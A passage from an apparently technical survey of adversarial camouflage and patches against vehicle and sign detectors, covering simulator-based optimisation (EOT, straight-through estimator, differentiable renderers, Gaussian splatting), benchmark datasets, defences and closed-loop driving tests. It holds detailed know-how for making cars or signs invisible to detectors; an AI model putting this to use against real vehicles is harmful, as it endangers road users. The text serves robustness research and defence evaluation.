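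The method assumes that T covers the conditions the real object will meet, and it guarantees nothing outside T. If T is too broad, there may be no solution. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which makes any perturbation ineffective.

### Neural networks that imitate the engine

If the engine has no gradients, an attacker can train a neural network to predict its output and use the network's gradients instead. In *CAMOU*, Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019) trained one network to imitate the simulator and the detector together. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the network takes a texture and a background scene, among other inputs, and estimates the detection score. The program searches for the texture with the lowest estimated score, adds it to the training examples, and trains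 the network again.

This loop matters because the search favours textures whose scores the network underestimates, and trying each new texture in the simulator exposes these errors. But a single score contains little information about why a texture worked.

Later methods computed a whole image instead. *FCA* (2021) uses a differentiable renderer to optimise a texture for the entire car against photorealistic backgrounds from CARLA. The renderer draws only the car, so the car lacks the shadows and reflections of its surroundings. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) show in *ACTIVE* that, as a result, the detector that missed the FCA car in its original renderer found it normally when Unreal Engine 4 drew it.

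In *DTA*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022) had tried to solve this problem by training a network to learn the lighting from the engine. They placed a car at 75 random locations in a CARLA map and photographed it in a range of plain colours, from 5 metres away and at 45-degree intervals around it. The network takes an image of the car in one colour and predicts the same image with the car in another.

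The network's design limits what it can learn. One part takes the original image and outputs twelve numbers for each pixel. A second part combines these numbers with the new colour by addition, subtraction and multiplication. For a door in the shade, the network might learn to multiply the new colour by 0.3 and add a little reflected sky. The first part never receives the new colour, so it cannot memorise particular textures.

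Training on plain colours avoids errors in texture mapping, but it gives the network no examples of how one painted area tints another, as a red bonnet might tint a white pillar next to it. DTA also projects its repeated pattern onto the car as if the surface were flat, which distorts the pattern on curved parts.

ACTIVE replaces that projection with triplanar mapping, which projects the pattern from three directions and blends the results according to which way the surface faces. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one car's UV layout. Suryanto and colleagues optimised it on five car models and tested it on five others. They also changed the objective to lowering the highest score for any class, because lowering only the score for "car" may leave a box labelled "truck", which would still make a vehicle brake.

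Fog and low sun were another problem. *RAUCA* (2024) adds a component that extracts the lighting and weather from the scene, and gives an example where only its texture hides the car in both sun and fog. The ALLUDE tests described earlier partly support this, because RAUCA's was the only one of three published textures that hid the car in all nine weather conditions. An extended version, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), optimises the car's UV texture directly to reduce mapping errors.

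These networks need a lot of data. ACTIVE used 50,625 images to train its renderer, although nine paint colours were enough for it to reproduce 50 others accurately. *CNCA* (2024) used 69,120 images of one car model, at four sun heights and four fog densities. Rain or a different car would require more images. *TACO* (2024) combines both approaches for trucks in Unreal Engine 5, using a differentiable renderer for the geometry and a network to make the result look realistic. It reduced the AP50 of the detector YOLOv8 to 0.0099 on unseen test data.

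A network that imitates the rendering engine may be accurate for almost every ordinary texture, but the optimiser searches a huge space and can end up at a texture for which the network is wrong. A score from the network is therefore weak evidence until the real engine has rendered the final texture.

### The straight-through estimator

Xu and colleagues keep the real engine and replace only its gradient. The straight-through estimator (STE) runs the exact processing forwards and uses a simple substitute backwards. For a patch in a scene, they write

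g = r(x + d) + stopgrad[c(p(x + d), e) − r(x + d)]

As before, c(p(x + d), e) is the camera frame after x + d has been printed and placed in its surroundings. The simple renderer r places the patch at the right position and angle but does not model light, weather or anything else in the scene. Stopgrad returns its input unchanged, but the software treats it as a constant when calculating gradients.

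In the forward direction, r(x + d) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels:

g = c(p(x + d), e)

The detector therefore receives exactly the frame that the engine or the camera produced. In the backward direction, the bracket is a constant C, so the software sees g = r(x + d) + C. A constant has no gradient, which leaves

change in confidence per change in d ≈ (gradient of f at the exact frame) × (gradient of r)

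Only the second factor is an approximation. An attack that used r alone would get both factors wrong, because it would also evaluate the detector on an unrealistic frame.

### A one-pixel example

Suppose a one-pixel patch has a value of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scene's shade multiplies it by 0.3. The true value in the frame is 0.18, but r ignores shade and gives 0.60. STE computes 0.60 + (0.18 − 0.60) = 0.18, which is the true value.

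Suppose also that the detector's confidence depends on the value v in the frame as follows:

confidence = 0.5 + 2(v − 0.4)²

The gradient of this function is 4(v − 0.4). At the true value of 0.18 it is −0.88, so brightening the pixel lowers the confidence. At 0.60 it is +0.80, so an attacker who relied on r alone would darken the pixel. The table shows what each choice does to the real frame after a step of 0.05.

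| | Patch value | Value in frame | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.597 |
| Step with STE | 0.65 | 0.195 | 0.584 |
| Step with r alone | 0.55 | 0.165 | 0.610 |

STE gets the size of the gradient wrong. It gives −0.88, but the true value is −0.88 × 0.3 ≈ −0.26 because the shade weakens every change to the patch. This does not affect methods that use only the gradient's sign, such as PGD with an l-infinity bound.

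Misalignment is more serious. Suppose the patch has a second pixel, B, to the right of the first pixel, A, and the detector's confidence rises when B gets brighter. The attacker should brighten A and darken B. If r draws the patch one pixel too far to the right, the program takes the gradient for A from the place where the frame actually shows B. It then darkens A, and the confidence rises to 0.610, as it did with r alone. The forward value is still exact, so it shows that the attack is getting worse, but the gradient keeps pointing the wrong way.

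Misalignment would affect a broad block of colour less, since most of its pixels have neighbours that need the same change. Xu and colleagues want to produce faint, fine patterns, which are the most sensitive to misalignment.

They write that the sign of the estimated gradient is always accurate, because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. This claim is too strong even with perfect alignment, because a sharpening filter can darken a pixel when its neighbour gets brighter, and a clipped highlight does not respond. The approximation is good when the camera's picture resembles the original file, as it usually does.

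### Results with STE in CARLA and on paper

Xu and colleagues rebuilt their 20 CARLA scenes from an evaluation by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They started from a harmless picture, a piece of city art. The optimiser rendered each new version of the patch in CARLA. It ran for 200 steps when the perturbation was bounded and 500 when it was not.

| Patch | STE | AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless picture | – | 43.29% |
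| Bound of 2/255 | Yes | 33.20% |
| Bound of 4/255 | Yes | 17.12% |
| Bound of 8/255 | Yes | 4.22% |
| Unbounded | No | 38.73% |
| Unbounded | Yes | 0.00% |

A patch that could use any colours but was optimised without accounting for the engine (second row) did less damage than one optimised with STE but limited to 2/255 (fifth row). The unbounded STE patch caused so many confident false detections that they outranked the real objects.

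The attack without STE is a weak baseline, however. Xu and colleagues did not include a patch made with EOT or one whose colours a program had matched to the scene, either of which might have come closer to the result with STE. They also tested the patches under the same conditions used for optimisation. They leave robustness to changing surroundings to future work and suggest combining their method with EOT. The figure of 4.22% therefore shows how vulnerable the detector is to a patch made for that exact scene, not to a poster that has to work all day.

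The paper's title refers to the physical world, but all the evidence on patches comes from this simulation, which models neither printing nor most of a real camera's processing.

The evidence from real objects consists of the six printed pictures. Here the simple substitute is the identity function, which treats the cropped photograph as if it were the original file. The table shows how many of the six pictures the classifier labelled correctly. Without an attack, the classifier got five right.

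| Bound | One-step attack with STE, print | PGD with STE, print | PGD with STE, file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 4/255 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 16/255 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The PGD prints made without STE left two or three pictures correctly classified. The STE perturbations were much weaker as digital files than as prints because the program had optimised them for the printer and the phone.

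The procedure was laborious because STE needs the exact result at every step. Xu and colleagues had to print a new sheet, photograph it by hand and crop the pictures before the program could continue. Each run of PGD took 13 sheets, one for the random start and one for each of the 12 steps, and the whole experiment took 113 sheets. An attack as long as the one in CARLA would need 200 printed patches, and adding EOT with 40 views per step would require 8,000 photographs.

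Cropping was also imperfect, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the resulting misalignment partly explains why the attack remained much weaker than a purely digital one. The smaller range of values that printers and cameras reproduce may be another reason. For roadside objects, STE is therefore mainly useful in simulation, or to a manufacturer that can automate the printing and photography. An outsider would also need access to the target model's gradients.

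### A differentiable renderer coupled to the engine

The renderer that Xu and colleagues used can only draw flat rectangles. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to objects of any shape with UNDREAM, a system that uses Unreal Engine 5 to draw the scene and Mitsuba, a differentiable ray tracer, to supply the gradients.

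Before the attack, a script reads the positions and rotations of the camera and the object from Unreal for each frame. It converts them to Mitsuba's coordinate system and builds a matching scene there. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Unreal renders the frames with the current texture.
2. The detector processes the frames, and the program calculates the loss and its gradient for each pixel.
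3. Mitsuba carries this gradient from the pixels back to the texture.
4. The program updates the texture and puts it back on the object in Unreal.

This is in effect STE with Mitsuba as r, although the paper presents it as a new kind of bridge. The forward frames are exact, and the gradient comes from a different renderer. It also has STE's weakness. The two programs differ in which axis points up and in whether coordinates are left- or right-handed, so a conversion mistake would send gradients to the wrong part of the texture. Phute, Hull and colleagues suggest rendering the object in plain white in Mitsuba as a check.

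Phute, Hull and colleagues attacked the detector DETR with two methods. Its mean average precision (mAP) fell from 100% to 45.3% under PGD with a budget of 50/255, and to 14.3% with no effective limit. A figure of 6.9% appears in the paper's text but not in its table of results. The attack needed far larger perturbations than the 8/255 patches, though the detectors and scenes differ too much for a direct comparison. They demonstrate the system on a simulated sphere, bin, car and umbrella.

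The optimiser mainly changed the parts of the texture that the camera could see. The method does not make the unseen side of a car adversarial, so the attacker has to include enough camera positions, as with EOT.

Liu, Wang and colleagues instead record the car's position and the light in CARLA, draw the car with their own physically based renderer, and paste the result back into CARLA's image. Their renderer replaces the abrupt changes of rasterisation with gradual ones. For example, a pixel just outside an edge might get 40% of the object's colour instead of none, so a small movement of the edge has a measurable effect. The gradients match the forward image exactly because one renderer produces both. But the texture is optimised on that renderer's version of the car, and could exploit its errors just as it could exploit those of an imitation network. UNDREAM uses the right frame, but its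 gradients are approximate.

### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

All of these methods optimise against a scene modelled by hand, whereas 3D Gaussian splatting builds the scene from photographs. It represents objects as many soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids called splats, each with a position, a size along three axes, a rotation, an opacity and a colour. The renderer projects the splats onto the image and blends them from front to back.

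For example, suppose a pixel shows, from front to back, a splat with brightness 0.8 and opacity 0.6, a splat with brightness 0.4 and opacity 0.5, and a background with brightness 0.2. The first splat contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and lets through 40% of the light from behind. The second contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the background contributes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, for a total of 0.60. If the second splat's brightness rises by 0.1, the pixel's brightness rises by 0.02. Splatting is therefore differentiable, and the program uses these gradients to adjust the splats until its pictures match the photographs. An attacker can use the same gradients to change the splats' colours.

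Unlike paint, however, ordinary splats can vary in colour with the viewing direction, usually through 27 stored numbers per splat, which helps to reproduce reflections. Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this in *ComplicitSplat* to make a digital car that looks normal from the ground and like a road surface from above. Ordinary paint could not do this, and they present the attack only as a threat to people who download splat scenes. But an optimiser can also produce this kind of unpaintable texture by accident, as Lou, Liang and colleagues found with an earlier attack of their own.

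*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by separating the car's surface properties from the lighting. Each splat stores its surface colour, roughness, metallic quality and orientation, and a standard lighting model calculates how it looks under a given sky. The attack changes only the surface colour, which is the same from every viewing direction. It can also light the car differently at each step.

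Lou and colleagues found that separating paint from light failed for whole outdoor scenes, because the photographs show the edges of a scene from too few angles. R-PGA therefore uses splats only for the car, and a neural network adapts the background to the new light. They criticise earlier work for relying on CARLA, but they trained this network on CARLA images.

R-PGA also changes the objective of EOT, which is an average over views and can hide the ones where the attack fails completely. Suppose one texture reduces the detector's confidence to 0.1 in nine views and leaves it at 1.0 in the tenth, while another reduces it to 0.25 in all ten. The first does better under EOT, with an average of 0.19, even though the detector still finds the car with full confidence in the tenth view. Lou and colleagues keep a running difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and light, and choose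 the harder ones more often. With their settings, a view with a score of 0.9 comes up about 2.2 times as often as one with 0.1. They prove that this is equivalent to minimising a smooth approximation of the worst case. Strictly, the equivalence holds only if the scores are computed for the current texture, but theirs are averages that include scores from earlier textures.

The simulated test used a car rebuilt from CARLA images to allow a fair comparison with older methods, so it does not measure the benefit of real photographs. The physical test used printed stickers on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5, with about 1,200 pictures per texture in three levels of light. The pictures were taken from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres for a full-size car. The table shows the AP50 of YOLOv3, the detector that the R-PGA texture targeted.

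| Texture | CARLA | Toy car |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 0.525 | 0.913 |
| DTA | 0.346 | 0.833 |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 0.328 |
| RAUCA, extended version | 0.112 | 0.345 |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.284 |

R-PGA has the lowest score in both columns. In CARLA, the detector already missed many ordinary cars, probably because some views were from directly overhead. A second table in the paper lists the same CARLA figures for the older methods under different names, so the ranking of those methods in CARLA is uncertain. R-PGA's CARLA figure is the same in both tables.

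On the toy car, the paper calls the extended RAUCA the best competitor and puts R-PGA's lead at 0.061. But ACTIVE had a lower (better) score than RAUCA, so R-PGA's lead over the best competitor is 0.044. Each texture was printed only once, so a difference of that size could come from the printing or the way the stickers were applied. The test also had no random pattern as a control.

Each of R-PGA's components helped in simulation. The average AP50 of six detectors was 0.068 with the full method, 0.126 without the relighting, 0.107 without the adapted background and 0.097 without the focus on difficult views. The texture was much less effective against two large, newer models that the attack did not target. AP50 fell from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP, so both still found the car in most views.

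## Generating labelled datasets for attack and defence tests

Optimising a perturbation, training a network to imitate the engine and testing a defence all require many labelled images. Several groups have therefore built tools that generate them automatically in CARLA.

### A street scene from a configuration file

Liu and colleagues developed their tool under GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a DARPA programme. The tool has two parts. The data saver reads a text file that describes a scene, sets up the scene in CARLA and records the sensor data. The annotator converts the recordings into labels.

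Their published example shows two pedestrians walking past each other. The file contains:

1. **Simulation settings.** The map is Town10HD, the rate is 30 frames per second, and recording stops after 300 frames.
2. **A seed.** This number fixes the program's random choices, such as which pedestrian model appears, so that a second run repeats them.
3. **Weather.** Nine values describe the sun's position, cloud, rain, puddles, wind, fog and wetness.
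4. **Actors.** The pedestrians cover the same 20 metres in opposite directions, one at 1.4 metres per second and the other at 2.0.
5. **Sensors.** A colour camera, a depth camera and an instance segmentation sensor, which records the object that each pixel shows, stand at the same point 4 metres from the pedestrians' path.

The simulation advances in steps of a thirtieth of a second, and all three sensors record every step, so their images show the same instant. The images also line up pixel for pixel because the simulated sensors occupy the same point, which two real cameras cannot do.

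At 30 frames per second, 300 frames cover 10 seconds. Three sensors produce 900 images, and repeating the scene in sunny, rainy and foggy weather brings the total to 2,700. Only 900 of these are colour images, and many are nearly identical. With CARLA's default 90-degree view, the camera covers 8 metres of the path. If both pedestrians walk at constant speed from the first frame, the first 90 frames show neither, and only about 80 show both.

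Liu and colleagues emphasise that a simulation can change one environmental factor at a time. Their foggy scene differs from the sunny one only in its two fog settings, but their rainy scene differs in eight of the nine weather settings, including the sun's height and the fog. If a model performed worse in the rainy scene, the rain would be only one possible cause.

Sensors can stay fixed, be attached to a vehicle or pedestrian, or move independently. An independent sensor can travel in a straight line, rotate within a set range, jitter at random, or do all three at once. The annotator writes labels in kwcoco, which adds the order of video frames to the common COCO format for boxes and masks, and in MOTS, a format for tracking objects and their outlines.

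Researchers can share a dataset as a configuration file instead of a large archive, and others can use the file to recreate the dataset or change a few lines to extend it. The software also runs in containers, so one computer can generate several scenes at once on different graphics cards.

### Exact labels and uncertain boxes

A person labelling a photograph has to outline each object. CARLA already records which object each pixel belongs to, so a program can automatically draw the smallest rectangle around an object's pixels and save it as that object's bounding box. The dataset generator *CARLA-GeAR* takes about eight minutes to produce 50 images with their labels.

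It is less clear which boxes to include. CARLA can supply a box for every vehicle in the town, including those behind buildings, so CARLA-GeAR uses heuristics to decide which vehicles the camera can see.

Partly hidden objects are another difficulty, because an exact label can cover either the visible part or the whole object, and the choice changes the score. Suppose a van hides 55% of a car that would otherwise be 100 pixels wide, so a label for the visible part is 45 pixels wide. If the detector correctly infers the car's full width, its box overlaps this label by only 45%, and AP50 counts it as an error. If the label covers the whole car, AP50 instead counts a box around only the visible part as an error.

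Labels can also be too detailed. Standard models have low accuracy on images from CARLA-GeAR. Its developers, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), attribute this to overly fine labels and to the difference in appearance between CARLA's images and real photographs.

### Demonstrations with the Intel and MITRE tool

Liu and colleagues at Intel and MITRE use their tool to show how attacks and defences can depend on narrow test conditions. In one scene, a child walks past a wall with an adversarial patch meant to disrupt a tracking model. A patch optimised on one video overfitted to it, one optimised on five generalised better, and one optimised on ten did best. With more videos, the pattern has to work without depending on one person's route or appearance. Expectation over transformation uses random image changes to similar effect.

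They also tested a defence that assumes a static background and masks it out. With a fixed camera, it removed the patch along with the wall, but when the camera jittered slightly, the patch stayed in the picture.

A simple defence of this kind might mask every pixel that hardly changes between frames. If CARLA's default camera turns by 1 degree, the background shifts by about 7 pixels, so most textured areas no longer match. The defence might recover if it aligned the frames before comparing them. The demonstration therefore shows that this defence relied on a still camera, but it does not rule out background removal in general. The researchers only had to add jitter to the configuration file to find this out, whereas on a real street they would have had to stage the whole scene again.

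Another defence, trained on low-resolution images, looked for unusual colours and fine detail. It located the patch in a low-resolution image, but in a high-resolution image it marked the wrong place or flagged many harmless areas.

Liu and colleagues give no success rates for any of these demonstrations, so it is unclear how much the extra videos helped or how often jitter defeats the defence. Testing all three patches on another set of videos would answer the first question with little extra work.

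### Patches on billboards and trucks

*CARLA-GeAR* automates more of the process, from designing the patch to scoring the defence. Its published datasets cover ten situations, all in Town10HD. Six have a patch on one roadside billboard, three have patches on two billboards, and one has a patch on the back of a truck ahead of the camera. Each situation has versions for four tasks: semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel by class), 2D object detection, 3D object detection with a pair of cameras, and depth estimation from a single image.

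For a billboard, the process is as follows:

1. The program places the car at random points within set limits around the billboard and adds random traffic. It saves 100 training pictures and 50 validation pictures without a patch, along with the exact positions of the camera and the billboard.
2. A white-box attack uses these positions to paste the patch into each training picture as an overlay and optimises it against one model.
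3. The program puts the finished patch on the billboard in CARLA, and the engine renders 50 test pictures.
4. Using the same seed, the program renders the same 50 views with a random patch and again with no patch.

The attack thus gets its gradients from the overlay and its score from rendered patches. *Car-STAGE* (2025), a later data generator for CARLA, describes the tool as creating random patches, but the random patches are only a control.

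The patches measure 3.7 by 7.4 metres and consist of 150 by 300 pixels. Each pixel is about 2.5 centimetres wide, which is what one pixel of CARLA's default camera covers at 10 metres, so the camera can pick up nearly all of the pattern at that distance. However, an attacker is much less likely to control a billboard this size than a small sticker.

Nesti and colleagues tried five weather settings on three billboards that faced different directions relative to the sun. Weather had little effect on the attacks, so they used a clear noon for everything else. The tool can also produce night, fog and heavy rain, but the comparison of defences does not cover these conditions because the models had not been trained on such images.

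### How the defences performed

Three of the defences, Z-Mask, FPDA and HyperNeuron, raise an alarm when they detect unusually strong activity inside the neural network. Nesti and colleagues score them by AUROC, the probability that a defence gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen picture with a patch than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table averages the paper's individual results over the ten situations.

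| Model | Task | Z-Mask | FPDA | HyperNeuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | Segmentation | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| BiSeNet | Segmentation | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2D detection | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| RetinaNet | 2D detection | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| AdaBins | Depth | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| GLPDepth | Depth | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Stereo R-CNN | 3D detection | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

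Nesti and colleagues call Z-Mask the most consistent method. It averages 0.77 across the seven models, only slightly above HyperNeuron's 0.75, and its lead comes mainly from the two 2D detectors.

Results also varied so widely between places that a test at a single billboard could have made the same defence look perfect or useless. With Faster R-CNN, Z-Mask scored 1.00 in three billboard situations but 0.50 in another and 0.58 with the truck. With GLPDepth, it scored 0.00 in two situations, meaning it rated every clean picture as more suspicious than every attacked one.

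Z-Mask can also cover the suspicious area to protect the model's output. AdaBins had an average depth error of 14.7 metres without a patch, and the patches added 6.5 metres. With Z-Mask they added only 2.1 metres, compared with 6.4 metres with LGS, a defence that smooths areas of fine detail. Z-Mask can help the model even when it doesn't detect attacks reliably. In one situation its AUROC was only 0.27, but it still reduced the added error from 6.0 metres to 1.7.

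The 2D detection results are less useful for judging how well masking works. The patches lowered Faster R-CNN's mean average precision by only 0.2 percentage points on average, which left little accuracy for a defence to restore. Nesti and colleagues argue, perhaps rightly, that this metric misses errors that are obvious in the pictures.

The alarm test has a more basic weakness, because it compares pictures with adversarial patches only to pictures with no patch. A defence that reacted to every colourful poster would score well on this test but raise constant false alarms in a city. Including the random-patch pictures in the comparison could have revealed this problem.

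### Photographed and pasted patches

Datasets of real images avoid the simulator's approximations but give researchers less control. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 patches, each designed to make one of three detectors report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the patches in public places with their phones.

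These pictures capture the effects of real printing, light and cameras. But their patches are fixed, and the pictures have no matching versions without a patch and no labels for the other objects in the scene. Annotators estimated the viewing angles by sorting the pictures into three ranges, and agreed unanimously on about 70% of them.

Braunegg and colleagues also pasted the patches into ordinary photographs. The table shows how often each detector reported the attacker's chosen object when tested on the patches made for it.

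| Detector | Pasted patch | Photographed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% |

Size accounts for part of the difference, because the printed patches usually filled about 2% of the picture and the pasted ones 5% to 25%. Among patches that filled less than 10%, Faster R-CNN reported the chosen object more often in the photographs (15%) than in the pasted pictures (7%), but errors of any kind were still less common in the photographs (41%, compared with 80%). A simulator could have separated the effect of size from other effects by keeping the patches the same size.

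Braunegg and colleagues then trained a detector to find the patches themselves. When it also learned to detect ordinary objects, its AP50 for patches was 0.943 after training on adversarial patches and 0.936 after training on patches of random noise. The noise-trained detector could apparently find nearly all the patches by their shape and busy texture alone. CARLA-GeAR's alarm test cannot rule out this kind of shortcut. The gap was wider for detectors that learned only patches, with an AP50 of 0.74 after training on adversarial patches and 0.48 after training on noise.

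Hingun and colleagues took a middle course in REAP, which pastes new patches onto 14,651 road signs in 8,433 real street photographs. To match the light, their program compares the colours of the photographed sign with those of a standard picture of it. It then calculates

colour in the photograph = α × patch colour + β

where α adjusts the contrast and β the brightness. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.10, for example, black parts of the patch appear at 0.10 and white parts at 0.40. Both steps are differentiable, so an attacker can also use REAP to optimise patches.

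To check the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch. The pasted patches differed from the photographed ones by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 28 steps out of 255. This is more than three times the 8/255 bound, so REAP is suitable for bold patches but not for faint perturbations. Like other overlays with a single correction, the pasted patches do not reproduce the edges of shadows.

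They then compared REAP with a simpler test that pastes one standard picture of each sign onto random backgrounds. The table shows ASR for one small patch (25 by 25 cm) and for two larger ones (25 by 50 cm each), using the version of REAP that groups signs by shape and size.

| Detector | Small, simple test | Small, REAP | Large, simple test | Large, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
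| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple test overestimated the attack's success every time, especially for small patches. It also ranked the types of sign differently, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it. Lighting explains much of the gap, since leaving out the light correction raised the attack success rate by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. But both tests are digital and neither uses a driving simulator, so the comparison does not show how far CARLA's results would differ from those with printed patches.

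The four sources of data have different strengths:

| Source | What researchers can control | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' tool | Scene, weather, sensors, movement and patch | Real light, printing and cameras |
| *CARLA-GeAR* | Patch, viewpoint, traffic and weather, with matched controls | Real light, printing and cameras; curved surfaces; variety of places |
| *APRICOT* | Patch design before printing | Replaceable patches, matching clean pictures, labels for other objects |
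| REAP | Patch design, size and position on the sign | Printing of new patches; changes of weather or viewpoint; shadow edges |

### Requirements for a sound dataset

The GARD programme's seventh evaluation shows how missing metadata can make a dataset harder to reuse. It used 20 CARLA images, each with a green board for the attacker's patch, and scored only patches overlaid on the images. Xu and colleagues wanted to render their patches with the scene, but the released data lacked essential CARLA metadata, so they had to recreate all 20 scenes with another Intel tool. Their AP50 results, described earlier, come from these recreated scenes.

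To rebuild a scene, researchers need the map, the seed, the weather, the camera's settings, and the position and rotation of the camera and every object. Most of this fits in a configuration file like the one from Liu and colleagues. Without these details, even simple comparisons are difficult. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* lists a mean average precision of 0.65 on a set of 20 overhead pictures without an attack, while Xu and colleagues report an AP50 of 44.81% on their recreated scenes without a patch. The difference could come from the pictures, the labels or the scoring.

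Even a complete configuration file can produce different images in another version of the simulator, because the materials and lighting may have changed. A dataset should name the exact versions of the simulator and the engine, as CARLA-GeAR does with CARLA 0.9.13 and Unreal Engine 4.26. It should also include the rendered images, because sharing only configuration files, as Liu and colleagues suggest, saves space but makes it hard to notice when a new version has changed the scenes.

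Every attack also needs controls from the same viewpoints. Xu and colleagues used a green board and a harmless picture as controls, and neither lowered AP50 by as much as two percentage points. They did not test a random pattern, which matters because random noise alone hid a car at dusk in the ALLUDE tests.

The test scenes should be ones that neither the attacker nor the defender has used. If researchers split a 30-frame-per-second video at random, almost identical frames would end up in both the training and the test set. *AD²* (2026) avoids this by recording its training and test data on different CARLA routes. But the same three attacks appear in both sets, so the test shows only whether a detector recognises known attacks on new routes.

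*RAUCA* optimised its texture at 20 locations in each of 16 kinds of weather, then tested it at other locations, both in the same weather and in 16 new kinds, including a dust storm. CARLA-GeAR's test pictures instead show new views of the same billboard for which the attack optimised the patch. They measure how well an attacker can do at a chosen location, not how well the patch would work elsewhere.

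A defence needs to be tested against an attack designed to overcome it. Armory's results show how much the choice of attack matters. On the 20-picture overhead set, Robust DPatch lowered mean average precision from 0.65 to 0.43, while Adversarial Patch lowered it to 0.05. With a JPEG compression defence, precision under Robust DPatch was 0.40, slightly worse than without the defence. Armory has no result for the defence against Adversarial Patch, because Armory's JPEG compression is not fully differentiable. The straight-through estimator could probably have supplied a usable gradient.

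CARLA-GeAR's comparison leaves out attacks adapted to the defence, so its results may overstate how well all the defences work. The risk is greatest for defences that detect patches by a known feature, such as fine detail, because an attacker can penalise that feature when optimising the patch.

Some defences cannot be tested on a fixed set of images. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, propose one that moves the camera and combines images from several positions. The defence chooses each new position during the test, so researchers need a scene that they can render again from there. An attacker who knows about the defence would have to optimise an adversarial patch for the views that the defence is likely to choose.

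## From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

A set of test images shows how often a detector makes errors, but a car does not brake or steer based on one image. Several programs process the detector's bounding boxes before the car acts, and each can discard an error, pass it on or make it worse.

### Tracking, planning and control

The first of these programs is usually a tracker, which links the boxes from successive frames into one object. A tracker typically accepts an object only after H consecutive detections, so that the car does not brake for a one-frame false detection. It deletes the object only after R consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives H = 4 and R = 6 for Baidu's Apollo driving software.

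Suppose a patch makes the detector miss a sign in 40% of frames, at random. The chance of detecting the sign in four frames in a row is 0.6⁴, or 13%, while the chance of missing it in six in a row is 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. The tracker therefore soon accepts the sign and rarely deletes it. If the patch works in 80% of frames, the two figures become 0.2% and 26%, and the tracker will probably never accept the sign. Doubling the ASR can therefore turn an attack that hardly affects the car into one that almost always succeeds.

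The planner and the controller then act on the tracked objects. Many systems use a PID controller, which calculates its correction by adding terms for the current difference between the planned and actual motion, the accumulated difference and the difference's rate of change. A brief error also has a limited effect because the car travels only a short distance while it lasts. At 10 metres per second and 20 frames per second, a car whose heading is wrong by 5 degrees for one frame moves 4 centimetres sideways. If the error lasts a second, the car moves 87 centimetres sideways.

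In a closed-loop test, the model's outputs move the vehicle and so change what the camera sees next. The new view may lead the model to steer back on course, or it may be so unusual that the next output is worse. An open-loop test cannot show either effect, because the next image comes from a recording whatever the model does.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank training sets differently. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares sets of training scenes in which other vehicles behave dangerously. One set gave the planner DiffusionDrive its lowest open-loop collision rate but left its closed-loop rate at 38.8%, compared with 37.5% before the extra training. Another set did worse in the open-loop test but cut the closed-loop rate to 19.2%.

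### Filmed stop signs in a simulated drive

Wang, Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether published stop sign attacks would make a car run the sign. They combined real images with a simulated drive:

1. They printed full-size signs with patches from three earlier attacks, called RP2, SIB and FTE, and set them up beside a real road.
2. They filmed each sign with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres, in nine distance bands, and ran object detectors on at least 400 frames per band.
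3. In the driving simulator SVL, they took the simulator's own perfect detections of a stop sign and deleted them at random, at the rate measured for that distance.
4. The remaining detections went to a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers, which drove the simulated car.

This design avoids most of the simulator's weaknesses in lighting, materials and cameras, because the detector never processes a rendered frame. But the program determines misses separately for each frame, whereas real misses probably come in runs because successive frames look alike. Scattered misses are less likely to make the tracker lose the sign, so the method may understate an attack's effect.

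None of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40, 48 or 56 km/h) in ten runs at each speed, even though their success rates on the filmed frames ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. Braking distance explains this result. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is 15 metres at 30 mph and 6 metres per second squared. At 15 to 20 metres from the SIB sign, YOLOv3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames, so the system was tracking the sign in time for the car to stop.

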